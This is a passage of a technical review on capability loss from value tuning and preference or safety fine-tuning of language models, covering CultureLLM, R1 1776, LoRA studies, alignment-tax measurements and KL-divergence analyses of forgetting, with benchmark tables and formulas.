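Some of the best-known attempts to change a model's values reported no loss of skill. An early one, *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), used the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions about family, religion and politics. The researchers picked 50 of these questions and paired each with the average answer from one culture. For example, the training answer to whether men make better political leaders than women was "Strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "Disagree" for the English one. They used GPT-4 to reword each question in about ten ways, keeping the answers the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, on this data once for each of nine cultures, at a cost of about six dollars per run.

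Li and colleagues checked for forgetting by comparing the tuned models with the original on GSM8K, a school maths test, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic tasks. They found no loss in most comparisons and some gains on BIG-Bench Hard. However, they give the scores only in a chart. They used 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, and an average over 2,100 questions has a margin of error of about two points, so they could have missed a small loss. They also suggest that cultural data may improve general reasoning, but this evidence is too weak to support that.

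The second case is a far larger model, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, released in 2025. The American search company made it by further training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, to remove Chinese state censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts, in several languages, that had triggered censored answers. It then trained the model on factual answers, whose sources it has not disclosed. This is only partly value tuning, because it changed whether the model would discuss a subject as well as what it said about it.

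Perplexity tested the tuned model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reports that its maths and reasoning stayed level with the original. For now, this is weaker evidence than a controlled study, because Perplexity was testing its own product and The Decoder's account relies on the same results. The weights are public, so outsiders can run the comparison too. The result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues, who found no benchmark loss during their fine-tuning.

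### Large swings after survey training

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the CultureLLM approach to open models and got much less reassuring results. They trained a separate LoRA adapter (the small added matrices) for each of ten cultures and compared three sources of data:

- Survey questions and answers, as in CultureLLM.
- The Wikipedia article on the culture, which ran from about 3,700 tokens for Spanish to 15,600 for English.
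- NormAd, a collection of etiquette rules with short stories about whether somebody behaved acceptably. It supplied between 27 and 239 examples for each culture.

They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They report F1, which is close to accuracy when a model uses all four answer letters about equally and lower when it picks one letter too often. The table gives the average over the ten adapters. All three models had already been trained for chat.

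| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.38 | not reported | not reported |
| Survey | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Survey and NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Tuning on survey data alone lowered Llama's score by 2.6 points. The paper's text describes the chat model as improving, but its tables show a loss. Tuning on NormAd alone lowered the score by almost 26 points, while tuning on all three sources raised it by 7. Gemma's scores ranged from 8 to 65, and Qwen's from 58 to 68.

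The amount of training cannot explain these swings. The NormAd sets averaged about 39,000 tokens, and the adapters trained on them six times, or about 234,000 tokens in total. The Basque run described earlier was about 45,000 times as long, yet it left some models' skills nearly intact.

The swings in score are also unlikely to reflect forgetting. The Llama adapters trained only on NormAd's etiquette stories scored 19.63, while those trained on the same stories plus the survey scored 50.43. If the stories had erased the model's knowledge of chemistry, adding survey questions about family and religion could hardly have restored it.

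The models that changed most culturally also did not lose the most capability. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured the cultural effect by having the models detect offensive language and similar content in each culture's own texts. Llama scored 29.61 after training on the survey alone and 40.94 after training on the survey and NormAd, the best result of any mixture. That second version also did well on MMLU. If skills and values competed for the same limited capacity, the models that changed most should have lost the most capability.

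Both scores may have risen partly because the model had become better at answering in the required form, which makes that comparison less reliable. Before training, about 21 percent of Llama's answers on the cultural tests were unusable because the model had not followed the instructions. Survey training cut this to 11 percent, and adding NormAd cut it to 9 percent. How well a model detects insults in Korean is also a weak measure of whether it holds Korean values.

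The same experiment offers evidence on whether a translated value dataset does more harm than an English one. The team trained one set of adapters on the survey in English and another on translations into each culture's language. For the chat version of Llama, the average MMLU score was 42.78 with English data and 41.61 with translations, though the Korean adapter scored higher with the translation (44.63) than with English (41.80). This suggests that with LoRA, the language of a small value dataset has little effect on capability. However, these adapters left the output embeddings frozen, so the result does not rule out the drift that Han and colleagues found.

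### What preference tuning costs

Several studies have measured how tuning on general preferences or safety affects a model's capabilities. None of their datasets expresses the values of a particular country, but the studies use the same methods as value tuning and similar amounts of data. On the whole, the models kept their factual knowledge but lost some of their ability to follow instructions. Maths results varied considerably.

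Kim and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO on human judgements of which answer was more helpful or less harmful. They used 43,835 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 42,537 for harmlessness, and updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 safety examples, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for DPO. The supervised stage alone processed about 4 million tokens, fewer than the 14 million estimated earlier for a value-tuning run.

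A third result is easy to misread. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5 7B that fall from 82.22 to 65.50. They had first trained the model on conversations, then frozen it and added one new layer, which they trained with DPO on general preference data. For every token, the finished system calculates one set of scores with the new layer and another without it, then mixes them:

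mixed scores = λ × (scores with the new layer) + (1 − λ) × (scores without it).

At λ = 0 the model is as it was before preference tuning, and at λ = 1 it is as tuned. Setting λ to 2 doubles the change that tuning made, which takes the model beyond what training produced. The score of 65.50 is for λ = 2. At λ = 1 the model scored 72.71, so the tuning itself lowered its score by 9.5 points, which is still a large drop. Llama 3.1 8B instead rose from 57.01 to 60.65 at λ = 1, then fell to 54.74 at λ = 2.

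The table shows the change in points from before preference or safety tuning to after it, using λ = 1 for Zhu and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Tuning data | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | −2.6 | −9.9 | −8.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmlessness | −3.1 | −6.4 | −8.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Helpfulness | −0.5 | −6.0 | −0.2 |
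| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Harmlessness | −0.5 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | −2.1 | −24.0 | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | −1.4 | −12.4 | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | General preferences | +0.1 | not tested | +3.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | General preferences | −1.0 | not tested | −9.5 |

MMLU scores never fell by more than about 3 points, but IFEval scores fell whenever the researchers measured them. Qwen's maths score barely changed in one experiment and fell 9.5 points in another. The second experiment started from a version of Qwen with different chat training, so the loss from preference tuning varies even within one family of models.

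LoRA did not protect the models here. When Sun and colleagues ran the same safety training with LoRA, Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8, whereas full training lowered it to 43.3. Its MMLU score fell by 10 points with LoRA and by 2 with full training. In the Basque experiments, LoRA preserved in-context learning better than full training did, so its effect evidently depends on the task and the settings.

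### The choice of examples matters

Kim and colleagues found that they could avoid most of the loss by training on fewer, better-chosen pairs. Llama lost an average of 5.4 points over five general tests when trained on all the harmlessness data, 1.1 with a random 5 percent of it, and 0.9 with a selected 5 percent. The model also learned the preferences best from the selected pairs. The share of unseen pairs for which it favoured the preferred answer rose by 10.8 points, compared with 8.7 for the full set and 7.0 for the random sample. On helpfulness, selection reduced the loss more, from 2.1 points with random pairs to 0.9 with selected ones.

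The selection uses three features of each pair. One is the reference margin, which compares how probable the starting model finds the two answers:

margin = average log-probability per token of the preferred answer − the same average for the rejected answer.

The first feature is the margin by which the model already favours the right answer over the wrong one. If the margin is large and positive, further training changes the model's weights for little benefit. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong preference for the wrong answer. The second feature is the difference in length between the answers, because a large difference can produce a large update that reflects length more than quality. The third is the overlap between the pair's vocabulary and that of general test material. The model learned more from pairs with less overlap.

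To check the first feature, Kim and colleagues sorted the preference data into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. Training on the group with the smallest margins lowered general capability by 0.08 points and improved preference accuracy by 3.3 points. Training on the group with the riskiest margins lowered general capability by 3.5 points and improved preference accuracy by only 1.8 points.

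Kim and colleagues found that training on preference pairs the model already got right by a wide margin was riskier for its capabilities than training on pairs it got wrong by a wide margin. This is encouraging for value tuning, since a government with different values would want to reverse the model's preferences, but the study did not test contested values. The researchers also chose their method's settings using held-out questions from the same general benchmarks, so the method may protect other skills less well.

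A small dataset can still do serious damage to one skill and leave another alone. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports eight training runs on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, each with the same 549 preference pairs about company filings. Some pairs favoured detailed answers over vague ones, and others favoured the right software tool over a wrong one. The training changed only 0.034 percent of the model's parameters. The average effects on three tasks were:

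- Extracting a company, section and date from a passage: accuracy fell by 0.55 points.
- Writing a structured request to a software tool: it fell by 3.5 points.
- Sorting a query into one of five categories: it fell by 30 points, from 93.8 to 63.6 percent.

The sorting task required a single short label, but most of the preferred answers in the training data were about 200 words long. This mismatch may explain why sorting got worse, but the extraction task didn't resemble the long answers either, and the tuning didn't damage it. Three tasks are too few to tell whether the mismatch was the cause. The loss in sorting also varied between runs, which ended with 49 to 77 percent of queries sorted correctly. A developer who tested only extraction would have concluded that the tuning had done no damage.

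### Erased or hidden?

A lower score can mean that training erased an ability from the model's weights. It can also mean that training hid the ability, so the model could still do the task but no longer does it under the test's conditions. Kim and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues (2024), among others, that attributes forgetting to a routing failure, in which the model no longer applies the right ability to a prompt. A better prompt may recover a hidden ability, but the model has to relearn an erased one.

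The first check is to count the answers that the scoring program could not read. Adilazuarda and colleagues let the model write up to 25 tokens, and their program searched for an answer heading followed by a letter from A to D. If it found none, it recorded the answer as invalid and entered "A". When trained on NormAd alone, Llama gave invalid answers to 72.3 percent of the MMLU questions, Gemma to 82.7 percent and Qwen to 10.1 percent. Every version whose training data included the survey had no invalid MMLU answers.

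The layout of the training data probably explains this. The survey examples had a question followed by an answer heading, as in the test. The NormAd examples had headings for the background, the story and the explanation, but none for an answer. A model trained on them six times could easily have learned a layout that didn't match the test.

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters and the score is the average of the F1 for each letter, a model whose answers the scoring program always reads as "A" would score about 10, and random guessing would score about 25. Gemma's 8 and Llama's 19.6 are both below the score for guessing. A loss of knowledge cannot explain scores that low, since a model that had forgotten every fact could still guess.

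If Llama's readable answers had been as accurate as before the training, its score would still have dropped from 45 to about 25, because 72.3 percent of its answers were unreadable. On these assumptions, unreadable answers account for about 20 of the 26 points lost. The figures are not reliable enough for a more exact estimate, because the paper's caption calls the NormAd-only rates "purposely inflated" without explanation and Gemma's score is slightly lower than its reported rate should allow.

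The same reasoning applies to the LoRA losses in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Llama's score on GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions, fell from 22.9 to 10.3 percent after LoRA safety training. Guessing would give 25 percent, so even the original score was not evidence of knowledge that training could have erased. Refusals or unreadable answers are a more likely cause, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

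**Free-form and probability scoring.** A second check is to score the model without requiring it to write anything. The program counts the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so no answer can be invalid. Kim and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests this way, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B got 68.8 on MMLU before any tuning. The same model got 45.4 in Adilazuarda and colleagues' free-form test.

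The prompts differed too, so the scoring method may not account for the whole 23-point gap. But the free-form test clearly failed to measure much of the model's knowledge. This also explains how Llama could "gain" 7 points on an academic exam from training on surveys, etiquette and encyclopedia articles. It probably just became better at giving its answers in the expected form, without learning any chemistry.

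Adilazuarda and colleagues also report probability-based scores, but these are of limited use. For the chat model, 19 of the 20 are identical to the free-form scores, so they cannot serve as a separate check. For the version of Llama without chat training, the two methods disagree sharply. The Bengali adapter had the highest free-form score (48.7) but the lowest probability-based score (22.5), while the Turkish adapter had the lowest free-form score (19.7) but scored 30.4 by probability. If those figures are right, the differences between cultures in the free-form results mean very little.

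Probability scoring misses failures in what a model writes, and the written answer is what people use. If a model assigns the highest probability to the right letter but then writes a story about table manners, it has kept its knowledge but is useless for answering exam questions. The method also doesn't help with IFEval, which tests the writing itself.

The third check is to put a few solved questions in front of the test question. Five solved questions can show a model that it should answer with a letter, but they can't teach it the thousands of facts that MMLU covers. If the NormAd version of Llama returned to its starting score with such a prompt, the tuning can't have erased its knowledge. The original model would need the same prompt, because examples might improve its score too.

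A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because the model needs in-context learning to benefit from the examples, and training can damage that ability too, as it did in the Basque experiments. The model might still have the knowledge even if the prompt no longer elicited it. Maths results are also harder to interpret than results on factual knowledge, because a solved problem can demonstrate a method as well as a format.

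In an example from Zhu and colleagues, changing only the prompt restored an ability that a preference-tuned model seemed to have lost. They gave the model a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces, then asked it to list the colours from last to first. It ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours, starting with black and white. When they added "According to the above passage" to the request, it gave the correct order. The model could still use earlier text, but it no longer did so without being told. Their preference data contained only single exchanges, which may be why. This one conversation shows that an ability can be hidden, but not how often that happens.

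Some losses remain on closer inspection. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* scored invented labels separately from valid but wrong ones in its sorting task. Halfway through training, the model often made up categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and 20 percent of its answers were invalid. By the end, invalid answers had fallen to 11 percent, but valid, wrong answers had risen to 26 percent, so most of the final errors were not formatting mistakes. The model may still have been able to sort correctly but lost track of what the categories meant in that prompt, though only further tests could establish this.

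### Can the skill come back without undoing the tuning?

Recovering a skill is of little use if the new behaviour is lost in the process. Removing a model's LoRA adapter, or setting λ to 0 in Zhu and colleagues' system, restores all of the model's old abilities but also undoes everything the tuning achieved.

As a compromise, Sun and colleagues averaged the weights of the safety-trained model with those of the original. Llama's IFEval score recovered from 43.3 to 62.1, close to the original 67.3. But its score on StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell from 99.9 to 83.3.

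Their own method tries to prevent the loss during training. It calculates the gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights) for a few hundred examples of general tasks. It then removes from each safety update any part that lies along those directions:

adjusted update = g − Σ (g · u) u,

where g is the safety gradient and the sum runs over the directions u to protect. The remaining update should, to a first approximation, leave performance on the general examples unchanged. Because the important directions shift as the weights change, the program recalculates them every few steps.

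With this method, Qwen scored 64.0 on IFEval after safety training, compared with 64.3 before it and 51.9 after ordinary safety training. Its StrongReject score was 97.1, slightly better than the 95.5 from ordinary training. So almost all of Qwen's loss in instruction following came from the ordinary training method and was not necessary for the safety behaviour. Llama recovered less, reaching 57.7 on IFEval with a StrongReject score of 94.5. Qwen's MMLU score also ended 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

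### A cost in other values

Tuning a model's values can also have side effects that skill benchmarks miss. For example, tuning a model to place more weight on security might also make it more deferential to tradition or less tolerant of pleasure-seeking. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) presents a way to measure such side effects.

They use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten broad types, including security, power, hedonism and stimulation. Their dataset has 29,568 items, each describing a social situation and an action that either expresses or suppresses a value. The model rates each action on a five-point scale, once before an intervention and once after it. Chen and Shen convert the ratings to numbers between −1 and 1, where a positive number means that the model endorses the value. The gain is the average change in the value they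 meant to alter. The side effect on any other value is

normalized side effect = average change in the other value ÷ size of the gain.

In a hypothetical example, an intervention raises support for security by 0.2 and lowers support for hedonism by 0.1. Its side effect on hedonism is −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5. Dividing by the gain in support for security makes weak and strong interventions comparable.

An average can hide what happens in individual situations, so the tax itself measures whether values move together. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen correlate the changes across all the situations. They then combine the correlations into one number for the whole system:

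tax = √(sum of the squared correlations) ÷ √(number of values).

When the tax is near zero, each value changes more or less independently. The intervention's effects are harder to control when the tax is high, because values then change in groups.

Chen and Shen steered four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt, and the tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Similar gains could come with different taxes, so a developer who looked only at the gain would miss the difference. When they steered on power, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gain of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09 with four examples, while GPT-4o-mini had a gain of 0.12 and a tax of 0.14 with two.

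However, the differences are mostly between models. Within each model the tax barely changed, even when the gain changed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a gain of 0.22 when steered on power and 0.76 when steered on hedonism, and a tax of 0.12 both times. The links between values also seem weak. If the calculation leaves out each value's correlation with itself, as the low totals imply, a tax of 0.09 to 0.15 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05.

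"Tax" may also be the wrong word, because Chen and Shen count any unintended change in a model's values as a cost, even one the developer might welcome. Schwartz's theory holds that human values are connected, so a model whose values all moved independently would be less like a person, and not obviously better adapted to a country.

Steering a model through its prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so none of these shifts can result from forgetting. General benchmarks would not detect them, so a developer who tunes a model on one set of values also has to question it about the others, even if its maths and reasoning scores have not changed.

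## What decides how much a model forgets?

When a developer changes only the amount of new training data, a model generally forgets more the longer it trains. This pattern fails when the kind of data or the training method changes too. If training length alone decided how much a model forgets, value tuning would be nearly harmless, because the Basque run processed roughly 700 times as many tokens as a typical value-tuning run.

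### More tokens, more forgetting?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each one on raw text from twelve sources, including Wikipedia, emails and maths problems. The fine-tuning sets contained between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, a range that would include most value datasets. Forgetting was the rise in the model's loss on general pretraining text, and one formula predicted it well:

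rise in loss = A × D^β ÷ [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E,

where D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning set, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of pretraining data mixed in. The team fitted the other five numbers separately for each source.

The exponent β, which measures how quickly forgetting grows with the amount of data, was 0.10 for Wikipedia and 0.48 for a collection of books. Forgetting therefore grows much more slowly than the data does: with 100 times as much data, the first term in the formula grows 1.6-fold for Wikipedia and 9-fold for the books.

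The kind of text also matters. For the largest model, with no pretraining data mixed in, the first term is about 0.02 after 30 million tokens of Wikipedia and 0.14 after the same amount of maths problems, which are much less like the pretraining text. Mixing in 1 percent of pretraining data halves the term for Wikipedia and cuts it about 28-fold for the maths problems.

The last term, E, is 0.05 or 0.06 for every source and doesn't depend on the amount of data. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps, and fine-tuning makes the steps larger again, which undoes some of the earlier improvement even if the model is trained only on more pretraining text.

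An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar pattern with LoRA. Forgetting followed a power law in the number of update steps and the number of weights trained. It was also closely related to how well the model had learned the new task, and the study concluded that forgetting is a consequence of learning.

Later results make that conclusion look too strong. Thede and colleagues trained Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron on legal text twice, with the same number of tokens and learning-rate schedule. One run used a fixed 10 percent share of replay data, while in the other the training program chose replay texts based on what the model was forgetting. Both models learned the legal text equally well, but the second forgot 43 percent less.

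### How far the weights move

Perhaps the number of tokens matters less than how far they move the model's weights. Elhady and colleagues measured this distance while training Llama 2 7B on Basque. Without English in the data, the weights had moved seven times as far after 100 steps as they had with it, and fifteen times as far after 1,000 steps. The first ten steps without English, which contain roughly as many tokens as a value-tuning run, moved the weights further than the entire run with English.

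If that result is right, volume can't be decisive. But the ten-step comparison comes from a single pair of runs, and it is surprising because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps and should have been only about 1 percent of its peak at step ten. The gaps at 100 and 1,000 steps are easier to believe and support the same conclusion.

Elhady and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by limiting how much the weights changed. After each training step on Basque text, they set every weight to 92 percent of its previous value plus 8 percent of its new one. The model trained this way without any English data kept nearly all of its in-context learning ability and did as well on Basque exams as the version trained with English.

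There is a problem with this apparently good evidence that weight movement causes forgetting. Taken literally, the averaging formula is equivalent to cutting the learning rate to 8 percent of its original value. But when the team cut the learning rate directly, to 10 percent, the model still lost a third of its in-context learning. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the published description of the averaging leaves something out.

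Distance is also a crude measure because it treats all weights alike. A small change to weights that arithmetic depends on can do more harm than a large change elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several predictors of forgetting on a small image classifier, with about 500 runs for each training method. Three measures of weight change accounted for only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting.

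The evidence on LoRA also counts against a simple rule about weights, because restricting how they can change evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a 205-million-weight model on 10 million tokens of maths. That result contradicts a common view of the method, expressed in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Earlier sections described losses with LoRA in Hungarian models and in safety training.

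### How far the answers move

Users notice a model's output, so how much the output changes may be a better measure. KL divergence measures this change, here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits as odd or even and recognizing items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after this further training, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of which training method had produced the change.

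The digit task has many correct solutions, because any even digit is a correct label for a picture of a 4. The team could so calculate which set of correct labels required the smallest change in the network's output. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The team also trained language models with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools. In those models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

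Other studies have found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. One of its Qwen models lost 14 points on other tasks with a divergence of 3, while another version lost 6 points with a divergence of 48. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though it had only six runs per combination of model and task.

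The Basque experiments suggest why the relationship can break down. The fall in a model's loss on local text is a rough guide to how far its predictions on that text have moved. In Elhady and colleagues' six runs without English, the loss fell by 0.2 nats per token for Llama 3.1 in Basque, 0.4 for Gemma 2 in Basque, 0.7 for Llama 2 7B in Arabic and Indonesian, and 1.6 to 1.9 for the two Llama 2 models in Basque. Their losses of in-context learning came in nearly the same order, from almost nothing to 25 points. (The models split text into tokens differently, so the figures are only loosely comparable.)

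But when the team added English, Llama 2 7B's loss on Basque text fell just as far, by 1.95 nats per token, and its in-context learning score dropped by only about one point. The change in its predictions on Basque therefore can't have been what destroyed that skill in the run without English. The English data probably helped by keeping the model's predictions stable on the kinds of text it had trained on before.

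Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a mathematical reason to measure the change on old tasks. They prove that

change in old-task score ≤ R × √(K ÷ 2),

where R is the range of possible scores and K is the KL divergence over a whole answer, measured on prompts from the old task. If K is zero, the model has forgotten nothing on that task. Divergence on the new task offers no such guarantee, and they argue that it is a useful substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar.

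### Training a model on its own answers

Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches a model to copy answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO, the model learns from its own answers. GRPO, which is also common, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger Llama model. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on other tasks, including maths and safety. All figures in the table are percentage points, and a negative loss means the model improved. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

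| Model | New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

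A small dataset can make a model forget a lot. The supervised datasets had only 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, and the models went through them twice, but Llama 3.1 8B still lost 28 to 38 points elsewhere.

For the models trained with GRPO, training on their own current answers did more to prevent forgetting than the KL penalty, which seems to have made little difference. Removing the penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except for Llama on IFEval. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but fine-tuning on new answers collected from it at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none.

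Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model training on its own answers can only sample ones to which it already gives a reasonable probability, so each update shifts the balance among familiar answers. Training on answers from another source can move the model much further from where it started. They also tested SimPO on correct and incorrect answers from other models, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This result matters for value tuning because DPO and SimPO usually train on fixed pairs of answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, for example, another model wrote both answers to each question.

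Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, forgetting began as the target moved further from anything the starting model produced. Luo and colleagues trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and medical questions, and found that standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. They argue that some earlier studies missed this because they used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining.

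### Learning rate and spare capacity

A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but it also slows learning. Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. The models with lower learning rates forgot less English but needed more steps, and below a certain rate the extra steps brought no further benefit. When Chen, Razin and colleagues cut the learning rate to one-tenth in their supervised runs, the models forgot less but did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data.

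Forgetting also depends on how much unused capacity the model has. Marek and colleagues pretrained some small models on 20 tokens per weight and others on 17,000. The lightly trained models then learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained ones were close to the limit of what they could store, so their English got worse as their Spanish improved. These models had only about 6 million weights, and a larger model should reach that limit later in training.

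Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that bigger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness when trained on school maths. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off between new and old skills was the same in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

### What it costs to change one stance

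KL divergence also makes it possible to estimate how large a change value tuning requires. Many preference methods use an objective that rewards good answers and penalizes movement away from the reference model:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution, here with β defined as above:

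new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal trained model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, and a later section considers how this limits value change.

Suppose that the reference model supports immigration in 20 percent of its answers to one question, and a developer wants 80 percent. The odds of a supportive answer have to rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a factor of 16. By the formula, supportive answers need a reward that is β × ln 16, or about 2.8β, higher than the others. The KL divergence on that question is

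0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.83 nats.

If 1 percent of the questions people ask are like this one, and the model's answers to all other questions stay exactly the same, the average divergence is 0.01 × 0.83, or about 0.008 nats per answer. On these assumptions, changing the model's values has very little effect on its answers on average.

The 0.83 nats is a minimum because it includes only the change in how often each stance appears. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses a version of this formula with extra terms for changes within each group of answers. If training also changes the answers' wording, length or tone, and this adds 5 nats to each group, the total for that question rises to 5.83 nats. Training on answers written by another author could easily have such an effect.

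The assumption that nothing else changes is less secure, because the model uses the same weights to answer questions about immigration and algebra, and the penalty in the objective applies only to the prompts used in training. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind failed to preserve performance on earlier tasks and also made their models learn less of the new ones.

If spillover moved each of the other 99 percent of answers by just 0.01 nats, together they would add more to the average than the immigration questions do. By Luo and colleagues' formula, accuracy on maths problems could fall by up to 7 percentage points at a divergence of 0.01 nats, though it might not fall at all. A very small average divergence therefore doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

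Related kinds of training do harm performance in areas they don't target. Training on Sun and colleagues' 10,000 safety examples lowered scores on IFEval, which doesn't test safety, by 12 to 24 points. Conversely, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, safety and helpfulness scores fell as maths training moved the model further from its starting point.

None of these studies measured the spillover from tuning on contested values. A developer could measure it with fairly little effort by giving the original and tuned models ordinary prompts about cooking, code and arithmetic, and calculating the KL divergence between their output distributions.

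If the spillover is large, Marek and colleagues offer a possible remedy. They gave a small Llama chat model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a hardware language, while penalizing changes in its predictions on those passages. This prevented almost all of the forgetting.

### One law, far apart on it

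These findings give the one-cost view some support. Language adaptation and value tuning change the same weights, and in both cases a model seems to lose old skills when its outputs on old tasks drift. Because a single law may cover both, Kim and colleagues have good reason to call the alignment tax a form of catastrophic forgetting.

But the two kinds of training can be at very different points on that law. Llama 2 7B's loss on Basque text fell by 1.95 nats per token, or about 490 nats over a 250-token answer. The change of stance on immigration needs 0.83 nats for a whole answer, roughly a six-hundredth as much. The comparison is rough, since a fall in loss only approximates KL divergence and both figures describe the new material rather than old tasks. The Basque figure also comes from a real training run, while the immigration figure assumes an ideal one. Supervised fine-tuning on another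 model's answers to IFEval prompts produced divergences of 48 and 61 nats in Chen, Razin and colleagues' two smallest models, so careless value tuning could make the difference much smaller.

If a model has no spare capacity, language adaptation and value tuning share one budget, because anything new has to displace something old, whether it is Basque grammar or a view on immigration. But the two would need very different amounts of room. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights could hold at least 16 billion bits. The labels marking the preferred answer in each of Bhatia and colleagues' 9,453 pairs contain at most 9,453 bits in total. The model may also memorize some of the wording, which would take more room, but it can change its stance without doing so.

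## Do localized models take on local values?

Developers of regional models often promise local values as well as fluency. On its model card for Sarvam-M, an Indian adaptation of Mistral Small, Sarvam AI advertises "a character that authentically reflects and emphasizes Indian cultural values". *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested such promises by comparing six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including Mistral, Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o. The models are no longer current, and Sarvam AI has since retired Sarvam-M in favour of the newer Sarvam-105B.

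### Closer to America than to India

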